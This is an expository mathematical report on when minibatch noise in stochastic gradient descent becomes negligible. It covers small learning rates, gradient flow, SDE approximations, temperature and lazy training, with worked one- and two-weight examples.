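# When SGD noise becomes negligible: lazy training, small learning rates and the optimisation of neural networks

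## Gradient descent, minibatches and networks with more weights than data

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training means changing the weights until the function's outputs match a set of examples. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes the weights in small steps. Each step is computed from a few examples picked at random, so the steps are noisy. The noise hardly matters under some conditions. One is a small learning rate, which lets the errors of many small steps average out into a smooth path. Another is lazy training, in which a network fits its data while its weights barely move, so it behaves like a much simpler linear model. Much of what mathematicians have proved about neural network training applies to one or both of these settings.

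### Loss, gradient and batch

Suppose there are n training examples, each with an input xᵢ and a target yᵢ, and write f(w, x) for the network's output on input x when its weights are w. The *residual* on an example is the output minus the target. The *training loss* condenses all the residuals into one number, most simply by averaging half their squares:

L(w) = (1/n) Σ ½ (f(w, xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

The loss is zero exactly when every residual is zero. (Classifiers more often use another loss, cross-entropy, which can come as close to zero as one likes but never gets there. Squared loss is easier to reason about.)

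The *gradient* of the loss, ∇L(w), is a list of slopes, one per weight: how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way against its slope,

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η ∇L(wₖ)

where k counts the steps and the *learning rate* η sets their length. When the gradient comes from all n examples, this is *full-batch* gradient descent. There is nothing random in it after the choice of starting weights.

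A full-batch step takes a lot of computation because it processes every training example. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, that means 50,000 images. SGD instead averages the gradient over a *minibatch* of B examples. With B = 100, it can take 500 steps on CIFAR-10 with the same computation as one full-batch step. Some textbooks, including *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), use the name SGD only for batches of a single example, but this report uses it for any batch smaller than the training set.

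*SGD noise* is the difference between the gradient on the random batch and the gradient on the whole training set. Suppose a network has one weight w and outputs w whatever the input, and the training set has two examples with targets 1 and 3. At w = 0 the examples have slopes −1 and −3, so the full gradient is their average, −2. SGD with B = 1 uses either −1 or −3, so its error is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The error averages to zero, as it does for randomly drawn minibatches in general, so the errors can cancel over many small steps. At w = 2 the full gradient is zero and full-batch descent stops, but SGD keeps moving because each example alone still has a slope of size 1.

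### Training time and gradient flow

Halving the learning rate η halves the size of each step, so runs with different learning rates are better compared by *training time*, t = kη, where k is the number of steps. A run of 1,000 steps at η = 0.1 and a run of 10,000 steps at η = 0.01 both have a training time of 100.

Dividing the gradient descent rule by η gives

(wₖ₊₁ − wₖ)/η = −∇L(wₖ)

The left side is the change in the weights per unit of training time. As η goes to zero, it becomes a derivative, and the rule becomes a differential equation, dw/dt = −∇L(w). Its solution is *gradient flow*, a smooth path through weight space determined entirely by the starting point. The loss falls along this path at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, so it can never go up.

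No computer runs gradient flow exactly, so it serves as a reference path that we hope real training stays near. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021) point out in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)* that SGD also becomes gradient flow as the learning rate goes to zero. This limit doesn't determine how small the learning rate has to be in practice. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023) write in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* that gradient flow often approximates both gradient descent and SGD well at reasonable step sizes, but they warn that continuous-time dynamics do not always correspond to a practical algorithm.

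### Curvature and the largest stable learning rate

There is a hard upper limit on the learning rate even when there is no noise at all, and one weight is enough to derive it. Let the loss be L(w) = ½hw², a parabola with its minimum at zero. The number h is its *curvature*, the rate at which the slope changes. The slope at w is hw, so a gradient descent step gives

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − ηhwₖ = (1 − ηh) wₖ

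Each step multiplies w by 1 − ηh, so after k steps w = (1 − ηh)ᵏ w₀. This shrinks towards the minimum only if 1 − ηh lies strictly between −1 and 1, which means 0 < η < 2/h. If η is below 1/h, the weight moves down one side of the parabola. If η is between 1/h and 2/h, each step overshoots the minimum and lands on the opposite side, but closer in than before. At exactly 2/h the weight alternates between two points, and above 2/h it moves further from the minimum with each step.

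Gradient flow has no such limit. On the same parabola its solution is w = e^(−ht) w₀, which shrinks for any positive h. For h = 1 and w₀ = 1, gradient flow reaches 0.368 at t = 1. Gradient descent reaches 0.25 at that time with η = 0.5, 0.349 with η = 0.1 and 0.366 with η = 0.01.

With many weights, the loss curves by different amounts in different directions. The matrix of its second derivatives is the *Hessian*. A quadratic loss splits into separate parabolas along the Hessian's eigenvectors, and the eigenvalues are the curvatures of those parabolas. The largest eigenvalue is the *sharpness*, and gradient descent on a quadratic bowl is stable only if the learning rate η is below 2 divided by the sharpness. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a bowl that has curvature 20 in one direction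 and 1 in the other, so the limit is 0.1. At η = 0.09 the error along the steep direction is multiplied by −0.8 at each step and shrinks to about a tenth of its size after ten steps. At η = 0.11 the factor is −1.2, and the error is six times larger after ten steps. In the shallow direction the error shrinks slowly at both learning rates, by a factor of about 0.9 per step.

Near any given point, a quadratic approximates a network's loss, and the same calculation applies to that approximation. The sharpness depends on the current weights, unlike in a truly quadratic loss, and it can rise above 2/η during training.

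### More weights than equations

*Interpolation* means fitting every training example exactly, which requires weights w that solve f(w, xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i. For the one-weight network above, these equations are w = 1 and w = 3, which have no common solution, and the loss is smallest at w = 2, where it is ½. An *overparameterised* network has more weights than equations, and its equations usually do have a solution.

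The smallest interesting case has two weights, a and b, and one example. The network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and both the input and the target are 1. The loss is ½(ab − 1)², which is zero everywhere on the curve ab = 1, including at (1, 1), (2, ½) and (4, ¼). *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) gives the general result that, for almost every choice of training data, the set of zero-loss weights is either empty or a smooth surface whose dimension is the number of weights minus the number of equations. In this example the dimension is 2 − 1 = 1, so the set is a curve.

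The solution that training reaches depends on where it starts. Gradient flow on this loss keeps a² − b² constant, so a run that starts at (1, 0) ends near (1.27, 0.79) and a run that starts at (2, 0) ends near (2.06, 0.49).

With a finite learning rate, curvature matters as well. At a point on the curve the sharpness is a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1) and 4.25 at (2, ½). With η = ½ the limit on sharpness is 4, so gradient descent can settle at the first point but not at the second. From (2.5, 0.41), which is almost on the curve but in a sharp part of it, a single step changes the residual from 0.025 to −0.055. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective* plots a run from this point that leaves the sharp part and settles in a flatter one.

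Having more weights than training examples does not guarantee that a network can fit the data. Misiakiewicz and Montanari give the simple example of a network whose output depends only on its first few weights. If there are fewer of these than there are examples, the network may be unable to fit the data, however many other weights it has. Even where solutions exist, gradient descent still has to reach one.

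### Fitting, path and prediction

Discussions of SGD often conflate three questions. The first is whether training brings the training loss to zero, or very near it (*fitting*). The second is whether SGD stays close to the *path* that noiseless training would take from the same starting weights. The third is whether the trained network does well on examples outside the training set (*prediction*).

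A network can fit its training data and still predict worse than another. Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, tuned the learning rate separately for each batch size and trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 9,725 steps. Its accuracy on test images was 94.9% with batches of 2,048 and 92.5% with batches of 16,384. They saw this kind of drop in accuracy even where the very large batches reached a lower training loss. This can happen because many networks can have zero training loss, as the curve ab = 1 shows, and their predictions on new inputs may differ.

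SGD can also follow the noiseless path closely without fitting the data. With a small learning rate, the one-weight network with targets 1 and 3 tracks gradient flow to w = 2 and stays near there, with a loss of about ½. Conversely, SGD and full-batch descent may both reach zero loss but end at different points on the solution surface, one predicting better than the other. We can also ask whether SGD follows the noiseless path in settings where interpolation has no clear meaning. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) studied training that makes a single pass through the data, so there is no fixed set of examples to fit repeatedly. They found that the only advantage of small batches there was that each step took less computation, and they describe SGD as taking noisy steps along the path of noiseless gradient descent.

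Here, a network "optimises well" if training drives its training loss to zero or close to it, regardless of how the network performs on new data.

### Why noiseless descent might be expected to fail

A loss is *convex* if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Any point where a convex loss has zero gradient is a global minimum, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a worse point. Network losses are not convex, as the two-weight example shows. The points (2, ½) and (½, 2) both have zero loss, but halfway between them, at (1.25, 1.25), the loss is about 0.16, where a convex loss would have to be zero. The gradient is also zero at (0, 0), where the loss is ½, so a run that starts exactly there never moves. *Fit without fear* (2021) concludes more generally that where the surface of solutions is curved, the loss cannot be convex even in a small neighbourhood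 of a solution.

For a long time, the natural inference was that noise lets SGD escape local minima. Kleinberg, Li and Yuan (2018), in *An Alternative View*, wrote that for problems such as training neural networks "noise seems crucial". They argued that SGD in effect descends a smoothed copy of the loss, without its narrow dips. They demonstrated this on a spiky one-dimensional function, with 100 random starting points for each noise level. Without noise, the runs got stuck in scattered dips. A moderate amount of noise brought every run close to the true minimum, and too much made the runs wander randomly. This shows that noise can help on a function with many narrow dips, but not that a real network has such dips between its starting weights and a solution. Some recent papers still hold the older view. For instance, *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic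 learning* (2025) describes deterministic gradient descent as a method that "will often get trapped in a local minimum".

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using all the images in every step. Their learning rate, η = 2/600, was small enough that the sharpness stayed below 2/η throughout training. The network still reached 99% accuracy on the training images, without minibatch noise or instability to move the weights out of a bad region. It is heavily overparameterised, with roughly 650,000 weights against 50,000 equations (5,000 images with ten outputs each).

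Neural network losses do have poor local minima. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) review work in which researchers found such minima with specialised search methods. They call it puzzling that ordinary gradient descent from ordinary starting weights does not end up in them.

Language models are a partial exception. In *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap* (2023), plain SGD falls further behind Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size for each weight, as the batches grow and the noise shrinks. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) reports that SGD can compete with Adam on models the size of GPT-2 when it uses small batches, tuned momentum and a cap on the size of the gradient. These comparisons cover a limited number of training steps, so they are better evidence that noiseless plain descent can be slow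 than that it gets trapped. Still, the evidence supports only the claim that noiseless descent often succeeds.

The leading explanation for the successes is overparameterisation. Misiakiewicz and Montanari describe a version in which a network with many more weights than data has such a large surface of solutions that most starting points lie close to some part of it, so descent only has to cover a short distance. They call this scenario "essentially conjectural" for networks in general. The conditions for it are much better understood in lazy training, where the distance is so short that the network stays close to its linear approximation throughout.

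## How minibatch noise shrinks with the learning rate

A small learning rate keeps SGD close to gradient flow whether or not the network trains lazily. To see how fast the noise shrinks, we have to add up the errors over a whole run.

### From one step to a whole run

Let ξₖ be the SGD noise at step k, so that a step is

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η∇L(wₖ) − ηξₖ

For a network with one weight, let σ² be the variance of the gradient across examples. Averaging over B independent examples divides this variance by B, so ξₖ has variance σ²/B. The step multiplies ξₖ by η, so it adds noise of variance η²σ²/B. With many weights, σ² is replaced by a covariance matrix Σ, which measures how much the example gradients vary in each direction, and each step adds noise of covariance η²Σ/B.

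Batches usually contain no repeated examples, which lowers the variance a little. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman (2026) derive the correction in *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. For a large training set, it multiplies the variance by about 1 − B/n. This factor is 0.998 for CIFAR-10 with B = 100, a half when the batch is half the training set, and zero for full-batch descent, which has no noise.

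Now fix a training time t. The run takes t/η steps, and if the errors of different steps are independent, their variances add:

(t/η) × η²σ²/B = ηtσ²/B

The standard deviation, which measures the typical size of the accumulated error, is σ√(ηt/B).

The variance of the noise in a single SGD step is proportional to η², where η is the learning rate. Covering the same training time takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, so the variance of the total noise is proportional to η and its standard deviation to √η. A learning rate 100 times smaller therefore gives noise with a tenth of the standard deviation. The often-quoted η² scaling also holds for the variance over a fixed number of steps, but a run with a smaller η makes less progress in those steps. Its progress and the standard deviation of its noise both shrink in proportion to η, so the noise is just as large relative to the progress.

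### A parabola with noise

If the two targets of the earlier one-weight network are −1 and 1 instead of 1 and 3, its loss is, up to a constant, the earlier parabola with curvature 1, L(w) = ½w². With B = 1, the noise is then +1 or −1 with equal chance, so σ² = 1. Training starts at w = 1 and runs until t = 1.

The noise averages to zero, so the mean of w over many runs follows the noiseless formula (1 − η)ᵏ. For the variance v, a step multiplies the existing deviation by 1 − η and adds fresh noise:

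vₖ₊₁ = (1 − η)² vₖ + η²

Starting from v = 0, this gives v = η(1 − (1 − η)²ᵏ)/(2 − η) after k steps.

| Learning rate | Steps to t = 1 | Mean of w | Standard deviation of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.349 | 0.215 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.366 | 0.066 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.368 | 0.021 |
| Gradient flow | | 0.368 | 0 |

The standard deviations are somewhat below the simple sum's √(ηt), which would be 0.316 for η = 0.1, because the slope of the parabola pulls w back towards the minimum and so early errors fade.

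The errors in the table come from both minibatch noise and the finite length of the steps. Finite steps put the mean off by 0.019 at η = 0.1, and full-batch descent has the same error. This error shrinks in proportion to η, faster than the noise does, while larger batches reduce only the noise. The two errors would be equal at a batch size of about 125 for η = 0.1 and about 13,000 for η = 0.001. So with a small learning rate and ordinary batches, almost all of the gap between one SGD run and gradient flow is noise.

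If the run continues, the variance settles where the shrinking and the fresh noise balance. For a general curvature h, noise variance σ² and batch size B, the condition is

v = (1 − ηh)² v + η²σ²/B

and solving it gives

v = ησ² / (Bh(2 − ηh))

For small η the stationary variance is about ησ²/(2Bh), again proportional to the learning rate. The variance grows without bound as η approaches 2/h, the stability limit of noiseless gradient descent. Below that limit, SGD keeps fluctuating unless the learning rate goes to zero or σ² does, as happens when a network fits every example exactly.

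Zantedeschi and Muthuraman derived the many-weight version of this formula and checked it on a quadratic loss with ten weights and curvatures from 1 to 100, using B = 64 and 2,000 runs. The average error, weighted by curvature, was within about 1% of the formula.

The amount of jitter also varies by direction, because v depends on σ²/h. Many theories assume that Σ is proportional to the Hessian, which makes the jitter about equal in steep and shallow directions. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) find in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* that this proportionality roughly holds for squared loss within a fully connected layer, but that with cross-entropy the noise rises faster than the curvature. That would put more of the jitter in the steep directions, but it doesn't change the dependence on η.

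### Convergence to gradient flow

Zantedeschi and Muthuraman prove that, for a fixed batch size and training time, the same scaling holds when the loss is not a parabola and Σ changes as the weights move, as in a neural network. They assume that the loss is smooth around the path of gradient flow, that this path stays in a bounded region, and that SGD stays in the same region with a probability that approaches one. They also assume that the noise has zero mean, a covariance that changes continuously with the weights, and a bounded fourth moment, which limits how often extreme outliers occur.

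Under these assumptions, the largest distance between SGD and gradient flow at any moment up to time t goes to zero, in probability, as η does. They also find the rate. If we magnify the gap by √(B/η), it no longer vanishes but approaches a random path U(t), whose distribution does not depend on η. In other words,

SGD at time t ≈ gradient flow at time t + √(η/B) U(t)

New noise with covariance Σ is added to U continually, and the curvature along the gradient flow path shrinks or stretches U. On the parabola, this approximation gives a standard deviation of 0.208 at η = 0.1, compared with the exact value of 0.215. At η = 0.001, both values are 0.0208.

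The smoothness assumption strictly rules out networks with the common ReLU activation, which has a kink at zero. The assumption of a fixed training time matters more, because the bound in the proof contains a factor e^(Kt), where K measures how quickly the gradient can change from place to place. The bound therefore gets exponentially weaker for longer runs. Where the loss curves downwards, errors do grow over time instead of fading. If the parabola had curvature −1 instead of 1, the standard deviation at t = 1 with η = 0.001 would be 0.057 instead of 0.021. A small enough η still keeps SGD close to gradient flow up to any given t, but no single η does so for all time.

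### A differential equation that keeps the noise

The usual way to keep the noise is a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which adds a random term to gradient flow:

dw = −∇L(w) dt + √(η/B) Σ(w)^½ dW

W is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose increments over a time dt are Gaussian with variance dt. Over a time η, which corresponds to one SGD step, the first term moves the weights by about −η∇L and the second adds noise with covariance (η/B)Σ × η = η²Σ/B, matching the mean and covariance of an SGD step.

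The learning rate η sets both the step length and the strength of the noise. Lanconelli and Lauria (2022) prove in *A note on diffusion limits for stochastic gradient descent* that a discrete process converges to the SDE if its steps shrink while the η in the noise strength stays fixed. Their proof assumes that the gradient of each example changes at a bounded rate and that Σ has bounded second derivatives. In real SGD, the step length and noise strength shrink together, so the random term disappears and the limit is gradient flow. The SDE is therefore an approximation to SGD at a small but finite learning rate, not its limit.

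The standard guarantee for the SDE approximation concerns averages. For any smooth quantity, the average over many SGD runs and the average over many solutions of the SDE differ by at most a constant times η, up to a fixed time. Ankirchner and Perko (2024), in *A Comparison of Continuous-Time Approximations to Stochastic Gradient Descent*, point out that plain gradient flow has a guarantee of the same order. Positive and negative errors cancel in an average, leaving an error proportional to their variance, and so to η. On the parabola, the average SGD loss at t = 1 exceeds that of gradient flow by 0.016 at η = 0.1 and by 0.00015 at η = 0.001. This excess falls by a factor of about 100, while the typical distance of a single run from gradient flow falls only by a factor of ten.

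The SDE can therefore be more accurate only by having a smaller constant, and whether it does depends on the batch size. Ankirchner and Perko calculate this for linear regression. In one of their examples, with one weight, Gaussian inputs and t = 0.5, gradient flow gives the best prediction of the average loss for every batch size from 3 upwards when the run starts at a distance of 1 from the solution. When the run starts at a distance of 0.1 and spends its time fluctuating around the solution, gradient flow is best only from a batch size of 88 upwards. They also explain why this ranking does not carry over to losses that aren't quadratic.

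For real networks, proofs of the guarantee require a learning rate below some unspecified tiny value, and simulating the SDE directly takes far too much computation. Li and colleagues' algorithm, SVAG, gets round this by replacing each SGD step with l steps of length η/l. Shorter steps alone would reduce the noise, so each one uses a weighted combination of two minibatch gradients, with weights (1 + √(2l − 1))/2 and (1 − √(2l − 1))/2. The weights add up to 1, which keeps the average gradient right, and their squares add up to l, which multiplies the variance by l and restores the lost noise. With l = 1 this is ordinary SGD. At any fixed η, it converges to the SDE as l grows, with an error in averages proportional to 1/l. The proof requires the loss and the square root of Σ to be smooth, and the gradients to change at a bounded rate, on average, from one point to another.

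Experiments with SVAG tested the SDE on a PreResNet-32, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. At B = 128 and η = 0.8, the accuracy curves for larger l closely matched SGD's, so the SDE described that run well. At B = 1,024 and η = 6.4, they converged to a different curve from SGD's, so the SDE did not describe that run well.

### Temperature and its limits

The learning rate and the batch size enter the SDE only through their ratio T = η/B, the *temperature*. If the SDE were exact, runs with the same T and the same starting weights would behave alike at equal training times. This is the basis of the linear scaling rule, which is to raise the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size when enlarging the batch to train on more processors.

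But the two runs of Li and colleagues have the same temperature, 0.00625, and only one of them follows the SDE. The other takes steps eight times as long, and T does not measure step length. The same problem affects the settled variance on the parabola. With T = 0.1, the variance is 0.053 for η = 0.1 and B = 1, but 0.1 for η = 1 and B = 10, and 1 for η = 1.9 and B = 19. With η = 2 and B = 20, the variance never settles.

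Li and colleagues derive a test for this kind of failure. The mean square length of an SGD step has a part from the noise and a part from the full gradient, and in the limit of short steps the SDE keeps only the noise part. The omitted part matters when the full gradient is large compared with the noise. For networks with normalisation layers, whose output does not change when the weights are rescaled, they compare the total variance of the minibatch gradient with the squared length of the full gradient, once training has levelled off. If the variance is smaller, SGD and the SDE must disagree by more than a factor of √2 on at least one of three basic quantities, such as the squared length of the weights. Large batches can therefore invalidate the SDE by making the noise too small. Passing the test does not guarantee agreement, but in their experiments a related calculation from a single small-batch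 run gave a good estimate of the batch size at which the linear scaling rule broke down.

Temperature, η/B, is also a poor measure of the noise when the batch is a sizeable part of the training set, because the noise also depends on the factor 1 − B/n. Full-batch descent has a positive η/B but no noise. In *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Multi-Index Models*, Fan and Wang (2026) find a similar boundary for problems where the number of weights grows along with the training set and the labels depend on a few weighted sums of the inputs. SGD's limiting behaviour depends on η/B as long as the batch grows more slowly than the training set, but batches that make up a fixed fraction of the training set have a different limit.

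Their analysis also clarifies how small the learning rate must be. With inputs of length about 1, SGD approaches gradient flow when η is much smaller than the batch size, that is, when T is small. At a fixed positive T, SGD and gradient flow remain different however large the problem becomes, and outside linear regression the SDE differs from both. Experiments are needed to find how high T can go before it changes what a given network learns.

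### Equations for the mean and the spread

In *Stochastic learning flow*, Schmid and Murray (2026) work from the discrete step instead of the SDE. They follow the mean m and the variance C of the weights over many runs from the same start. In one step, the average movement is proportional to η and the average squared movement is proportional to η². Each step takes time η, so per unit time the drift has no factor of η and the diffusion is proportional to η. In textbook Brownian motion, by contrast, the random kicks scale with the square root of the time step, so drift and diffusion are equally important.

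For one weight, if the curvature h is the same in every batch, their equations reduce to

D m = −L′(m) − ½C L‴(m)

D C = −2hC + ηh²C + ησ²/B

The operator D = d/dt + (η/2) d²/dt² is the rate of change with a small correction for the jumps between steps. In the first equation, the spread of the weights, C, pushes the mean towards places with lower curvature, and this push disappears as η goes to zero if C does. In the second, ησ²/B is the noise that minibatch sampling adds, and −2hC is the effect of the slope on the spread.

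The term ηh²C comes from the finite step size. Setting the right side to zero gives C = ησ²/(Bh(2 − ηh)), which is exact for the parabola. The SDE lacks this term and gives C = ησ²/(2Bh), which stays finite at every learning rate, so the SDE does not predict the instability at a curvature of 2/η.

Schmid and Murray compared the equations with 800 SGD runs on a two-layer linear network with eight weights. When η was small or B was large, both gradient flow and the new equations matched the average loss curve. As η rose or B fell, gradient flow became much less accurate than the new equations. The runs spread apart where the loss curved downwards and came back together afterwards, as the equations predicted, although the equations overestimated the peak spread when batches were small. In a small nonlinear classifier of handwritten zeros and ones, the predicted total variance was within 10%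 of the measured variance at low and intermediate noise.

The equations assume that the weights have a roughly Gaussian distribution across runs, and they failed when small batches made the distribution strongly non-Gaussian. They also track a covariance for every pair of weights, so they have been tested only on networks with up to a few thousand weights. Nobody knows yet whether they are as accurate in larger networks.

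### What a small learning rate costs

With B = 100, training up to t = 100 takes two passes through CIFAR-10 at η = 0.1 and 200 passes at η = 0.001. The standard deviation of the noise scales with √η, so this hundredfold increase in computation reduces it tenfold.

A run computes B × t/η = t/T example gradients, so halving the temperature T doubles the computation, whether we halve η or double B. Many processors can share a large batch, whereas the steps have to follow one another. But a smaller η also reduces the error from finite steps, which a larger batch leaves unchanged.

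The training time itself can be long. In a direction with curvature 1, gradient flow needs t = 4.6 to reduce an error to 1% of its starting size. If the sharpness is 100, the learning rate has to be below 0.02 for stability, and covering that time with η = 0.01 takes 460 steps. Lowering η to 0.0001 to suppress the noise raises this to 46,000 steps.

If only the end point matters, lowering the learning rate late in training reduces the noise in fewer steps than using a small rate throughout. On the noisy parabola, 50 steps at η = 0.1 followed by 3,000 steps at η = 0.001 leave a standard deviation of 0.025. Using η = 0.001 throughout would take 8,000 steps to reach the same training time and leave a standard deviation of 0.022. Li and colleagues also cut the learning rate in their CIFAR-10 runs, by a factor of ten at pass 250 of 300. The late cut works on the parabola because there is only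 one minimum to return to, unlike in an overparameterised network.

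## Lazy training, in which a network fits the data while its weights barely move

When SGD stays close to gradient flow, we still have to work out where gradient flow leads. This is hard for a neural network because the effect of each weight on the output changes as the weights move. In lazy training these effects stay almost constant, which makes the problem tractable.

### The linear approximation

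Write w₀ for the initial weights and ∇f(w₀, x) for the gradient of the network's output (not its loss) with respect to the weights. The *linear approximation* is the first-order Taylor expansion around w₀:

f_lin(w, x) = f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

The linear approximation is linear in the weights but usually not in the input x. Misiakiewicz and Montanari write it out for a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σ aᵢσ(uᵢ·x), where uᵢ and aᵢ are the input and output weights of hidden unit i and σ is the activation function. Training the approximation adds multiples of the functions σ(uᵢ·x) and σ′(uᵢ·x)x to the initial output. Every uᵢ in these functions keeps its initial random value, so training changes only their coefficients.

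Any smooth network stays close to f_lin for the first few steps. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) calls training *lazy* when the network stays close to f_lin until the run stops.

### The inverse relative scale

Training is lazy if the loss falls a lot before the network's derivative changes much. To turn this into a formula, let f(w) be the list of outputs on all the training examples, y the list of targets, Df and D²f the first and second derivatives of f, and ‖·‖ the size of each. In one small step of gradient descent, the loss falls by a fraction of about η‖∇L‖²/L, while Df changes by a fraction of at most η‖∇L‖·‖D²f‖/‖Df‖. For the squared loss L = ½‖f − y‖², the gradient has size about ‖Df‖·‖f − y‖. Requiring the first fraction to be much larger than the second then gives, apart from a factor of 2,

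κ = ‖f(w₀) − y‖ · ‖D²f(w₀)‖ / ‖Df(w₀)‖² ≪ 1

Chizat and colleagues call κ the *inverse relative scale*. It is roughly the fraction by which the derivative changes as the network fits the data. To remove an initial error of size e, the weights have to move about e/‖Df‖. Over that distance the derivative changes by about e‖D²f‖/‖Df‖, which is κ times its starting size.

A small κ is enough to indicate laziness, but a network can be lazy without it. κ depends on ‖Df‖, which measures the outputs' strongest response to the weights. Some combinations of outputs may respond much more weakly, and the weights must move further to correct those. Misiakiewicz and Montanari give a stricter condition, based on the weakest response, which guarantees that the network has a zero-loss solution near the linear model's.

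### A model with one weight

The model f(w) = α(w² − 1), where α is the *output scale*, has a starting weight of 1 and a target of 1. Its initial output is zero, so the initial error is 1. The first and second derivatives at w = 1 are both 2α, so κ = 2α/(2α)² = 1/(2α).

The model reaches its target at w = √(1 + 1/α). Its linear approximation is 2α(w − 1), which reaches the target at w = 1 + 1/(2α).

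| Output scale α | Inverse relative scale κ | Solution | Linear model's solution | Change in derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.4142 | 1.5 | 41% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.0488 | 1.05 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 0.005 | 1.00499 | 1.005 | 0.5% |

At α = 100 the output rises by 200 per unit of weight, so the weight only has to move by 0.005, and over that distance the curve w² is almost straight. Each tenfold increase in α makes the movement roughly ten times smaller and the gap between the two solutions roughly a hundred times smaller.

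### What a large output scale guarantees

Chizat and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for any smooth model αh(w) whose initial output h(w₀) is zero. They divide the loss by α², because otherwise the outputs would move α² times faster: α enters once through the gradient and once more when the moving weights change the output. Let w(t) be the gradient flow of the model and w̄(t) that of its linear approximation h̄. Up to any fixed training time, as α grows,

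‖w(t) − w₀‖ = O(1/α)

‖w(t) − w̄(t)‖ = O(1/α²)

‖αh(w(t)) − αh̄(w̄(t))‖ = O(1/α)

where O(1/α) means at most some constant times 1/α. The gap between the paths therefore shrinks faster than the movement itself.

The proof starts from the initial loss, which is of order 1/α² because the loss is divided by α². Under gradient flow the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of the weights, so in a fixed time the weights can move a distance of order 1/α at most. The derivative of h then also changes by order 1/α. The outputs of the two models therefore move at speeds that differ by order 1/α, so they drift apart by at most order 1/α. The weights' speed has an extra factor of 1/α, so the gap between the two models' weights is of order 1/α².

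The constants can grow exponentially with the training time. For squared loss, a milder bound limits the gap in outputs, as a fraction of the initial error, to at most about K²κ, where K is the training time counted in gradient descent steps of roughly the longest safe length. Even this bound is loose for the one-weight model, whose output at α = 100 never differs from the linear model's by more than about 0.0016. For overparameterised models with squared loss, there are also bounds that hold for all time, but the bound on the gap between the weights has an extra factor of log α.

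### Why the initial output has to be near zero

For the model αh, the inverse relative scale works out as

κ = ‖h(w₀) − y/α‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖²

If h(w₀) is zero, κ is proportional to 1/α. Otherwise, κ levels off at a positive value as α grows, because the initial error grows as fast as the derivative.

If the one-weight model starts at w = 2 instead of 1, its initial output is 3α, and κ approaches 0.375 as α grows. With α = 100, training must reduce the output from 300 to 1, so the weight moves from 2 to 1.005, while the linear model's weight stops at 1.2525.

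The simplest remedy is to subtract the initial output and train α(f(w, x) − f(w₀, x)), which leaves the derivative unchanged. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues did this in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) and found that training at large α failed to converge without the subtraction. Another remedy is to pair every hidden unit with one that has the same input weights and the opposite output weight, so that their contributions cancel at the start.

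### Large initial weights

A network can be lazy without an explicit α. In a network with q layers, ReLU activations and no biases, multiplying every weight by λ multiplies the output by λ^q. Starting with weights λ times larger therefore has the same effect on κ as an output scale of λ^q, again provided that the initial output stays small.

The earlier two-weight network, with output ab and target 1, has q = 2. If it starts at (λ, 0), its output is zero, its first derivative has size λ and its second derivative has size 1, so κ = 1/λ². In the following examples, the linear model and gradient flow end closer together as λ grows. From (1, 0), the linear model ends at (1, 1) and gradient flow at (1.27, 0.79). From (2, 0), they end at (2, 0.5) and (2.06, 0.49). From (10, 0), where κ is 0.01, both end at (10, 0.1) to three decimal places.

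Chizat and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 20 hidden units on 15 points in the plane, using targets produced by another network with only three hidden units. With small initial weights, the hidden units turned towards the directions of those three units, but with large initial weights they hardly moved. Both runs reached nearly zero training loss.

### Width and the scale of the output

Width can also produce laziness, depending on how the output scale changes with it. Take a network with one hidden layer of m units, f(x) = α Σ aᵢσ(uᵢ·x), and independent initial weights with mean zero and typical size 1. Ignoring constants, the ingredients of κ are:

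- ‖Df‖² is mα², because m units each contribute α².
- ‖D²f‖ is α, because weights in different units do not interact.
- The initial error is 1 + α√m, where the 1 is the target and α√m is the initial output, a sum of m terms with random signs.

Together, these give κ ≈ 1/(mα) + 1/√m. With α = 1/√m, κ ≈ 2/√m, which goes to zero as the network gets wider. With α = 1/m, κ stays around 1 however wide the network is.

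Suppose the output of a network with m units has to change by 1, and each unit's contribution, before the factor α, changes by δ. The total change is mαδ, so δ has to be 1/(mα). In a network of 10,000 units, this is 0.01 with the 1/√m scaling and 1 with the 1/m scaling. For weights that started at around 1, a change of 0.01 is tiny, while a change of 1 is as large as the weights themselves.

The 1/√m scaling corresponds to standard random initialisation, which keeps the initial output about the same size at any width m. The 1/m scaling leads to the *mean-field limit*, in which researchers use an equation for the distribution of hidden units instead of tracking individual weights.

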